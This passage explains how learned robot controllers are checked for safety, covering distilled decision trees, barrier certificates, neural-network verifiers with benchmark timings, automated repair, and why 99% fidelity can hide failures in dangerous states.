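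König and colleagues also use failed proofs to improve trees. Their program traces each failure back to earlier states and starts half of the practice runs there. In 53 of 60 attempts on the hill-climbing task, this produced a tree that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps, compared with 46 when all practice runs started from ordinary states. On the pole task, it raised the average number of provably safe steps from 64 to at least 93, but the trees' average score fell from 496 to 423.

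The verifier ran out of memory in most of the pole-balancing attempts. These trees had at most 128 final branches, and the task involves only four quantities, so even small trees can be hard to verify over many steps.

Following the robot step by step also can't prove that it is safe forever. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on drug delivery, describes the usual alternative, a **barrier certificate**. This is a condition that marks out a set of safe states, together with a proof that the system never leaves the set. For the robot in the separation-distance example, ignoring measurement errors and reach, the condition could be

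d ≥ 0.48v + 0.15v²

The right-hand side is the distance the robot needs if it starts braking now and the person approaches at 1.6 m/s. Full braking always preserves this condition, so the program only has to check that every other command preserves it for one more step. For example, suppose a branch keeps the robot at 1 m/s for another 0.1 s. The gap can shrink by up to 0.26 m in that time, and the robot then needs another 0.63 m to stop, so the branch is safe if it applies only when the gap is at least 0.89 m. If all the branches pass, the robot can always stop in time, however long it runs, provided nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s.

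### Have networks caught up?

In 2018, decision trees were much easier to check than neural networks. Bastani and colleagues measured how far a state in Atari Pong could change before the policy chose a different action. This took less than 3 seconds per state for the tree. For a neural network, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of the states and found no answer within an hour for the fifth. Proofs over time were harder still, because a common method needs a separate copy of the network for every time step, which can make the problem too large to solve (*Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees*, 2023).

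*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a current verifier that instead calculates a guaranteed lower limit for a quantity over a region of states. For the warehouse robot, this quantity could be the Q-value of stopping minus the highest Q-value of any other action, for all states with a person within 0.5 m. If the limit is above 0, the network always stops in that region. If it isn't, the verifier divides the region and tries again on each part, where the limits are more accurate. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once.

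Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, extended this approach to networks that control a moving system. They compared their program, CLIPPER, with older and competing verifiers on a set of standard problems. Some of their results, in seconds, were:

| Problem | Quantities | Time steps | OVERTVerify | CORA | CLIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 111 | 60.4 | 0.5 |
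| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 16,348 | 13.3 | 79.1 |
| Navigation, second version | 4 | 30 | unsupported | 7.4 | 105.5 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | unsupported | no proof | no proof |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | unsupported | no proof | no proof |

The older solver OVERTVerify took four and a half hours for the unicycle, while CORA took 13 seconds. Trees have therefore lost much of their advantage on small problems. However, these times can't be compared directly with the times for the pole-balancing trees, because the tasks, hardware and numbers of steps differ. The docking problem also shows that having few quantities doesn't guarantee a proof.

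The warehouse robot would be harder to verify than most of these systems, whichever controller it used. The distances its laser measures depend on the shape and position of everything around it, so a proof about its behavior over time would need a model of the warehouse as well as of the robot and the person.

Engineers can repair a readable tree by hand, as Bastani and colleagues did by adding one condition, but automatic methods can now repair other controllers too. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses failed proofs to find where a controller needs correcting, then corrects it and verifies the result. It also describes controllers that give the same command throughout each of a finite number of regions. Such a controller can be almost as simple to verify as a tree, even when it comes from a neural network.

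### A copy that agrees 99% of the time

Suppose an engineer compares two copies with the warehouse network on 100,000 states. In 1,000 of these, a person is dangerously close. Each copy disagrees with the network in 1,000 states:

| | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in the 99,000 ordinary states | 1,000 | 0 |
| Disagreements in the 1,000 dangerous states | 0 | 1,000 |
| Fidelity | 99% | 99% |
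| Fidelity with VIPER's weights of 2 and 200 | 99.5% | 50% |

If the network keeps the commanded speed in ordinary states and stops in dangerous ones, copy B could consist of the single rule "keep the commanded speed". This rule is readable and agrees with the network 99% of the time, but it would never stop the robot for a person.

Bastani and colleagues prove that counting disagreements can rank the worse of two policies higher. In their example, an agent moves along a row of states, and the best policy goes left and turns off just before the end to collect the largest reward. One copy always goes left. It disagrees with the best policy in only one state on its way, but there it misses the turn and earns nothing. Another copy always goes right, so it disagrees almost everywhere, but it collects a reward nearly as large at the other end.

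An engineer should therefore report fidelity separately for dangerous states, and measure it while the copy is driving. Recordings of the network driving may contain few dangerous states because the network avoids them, but a worse copy would get into them more often.

A copy can be unsafe even if it closely matches the network everywhere. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* converts a network into an equivalent decision tree, but the tree has all the network's faults, including any that come from a badly designed reward.

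Whether to install the network or the copy depends on the evidence for each. If an engineer has proved the copy safe under a realistic model but has only test results for the network, the copy is the better choice, even if it delivers somewhat less. If there is no proof for either, the copy isn't safer just because people can read it. In simplified Pong, the network played better than the tree copied from it until Bastani and colleagues found and repaired the tree's fault. If both have been proved safe to the same standard, the company can choose the more efficient one, or the copy if it expects to change the rules often.

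If the company installs the network, it shouldn't submit the copy's rules as safety documentation. With copy A, an assessor would read rules that the robot breaks in 1% of ordinary states. If a copy stopped in every dangerous state where the network doesn't, the assessor could approve a robot that hits people.
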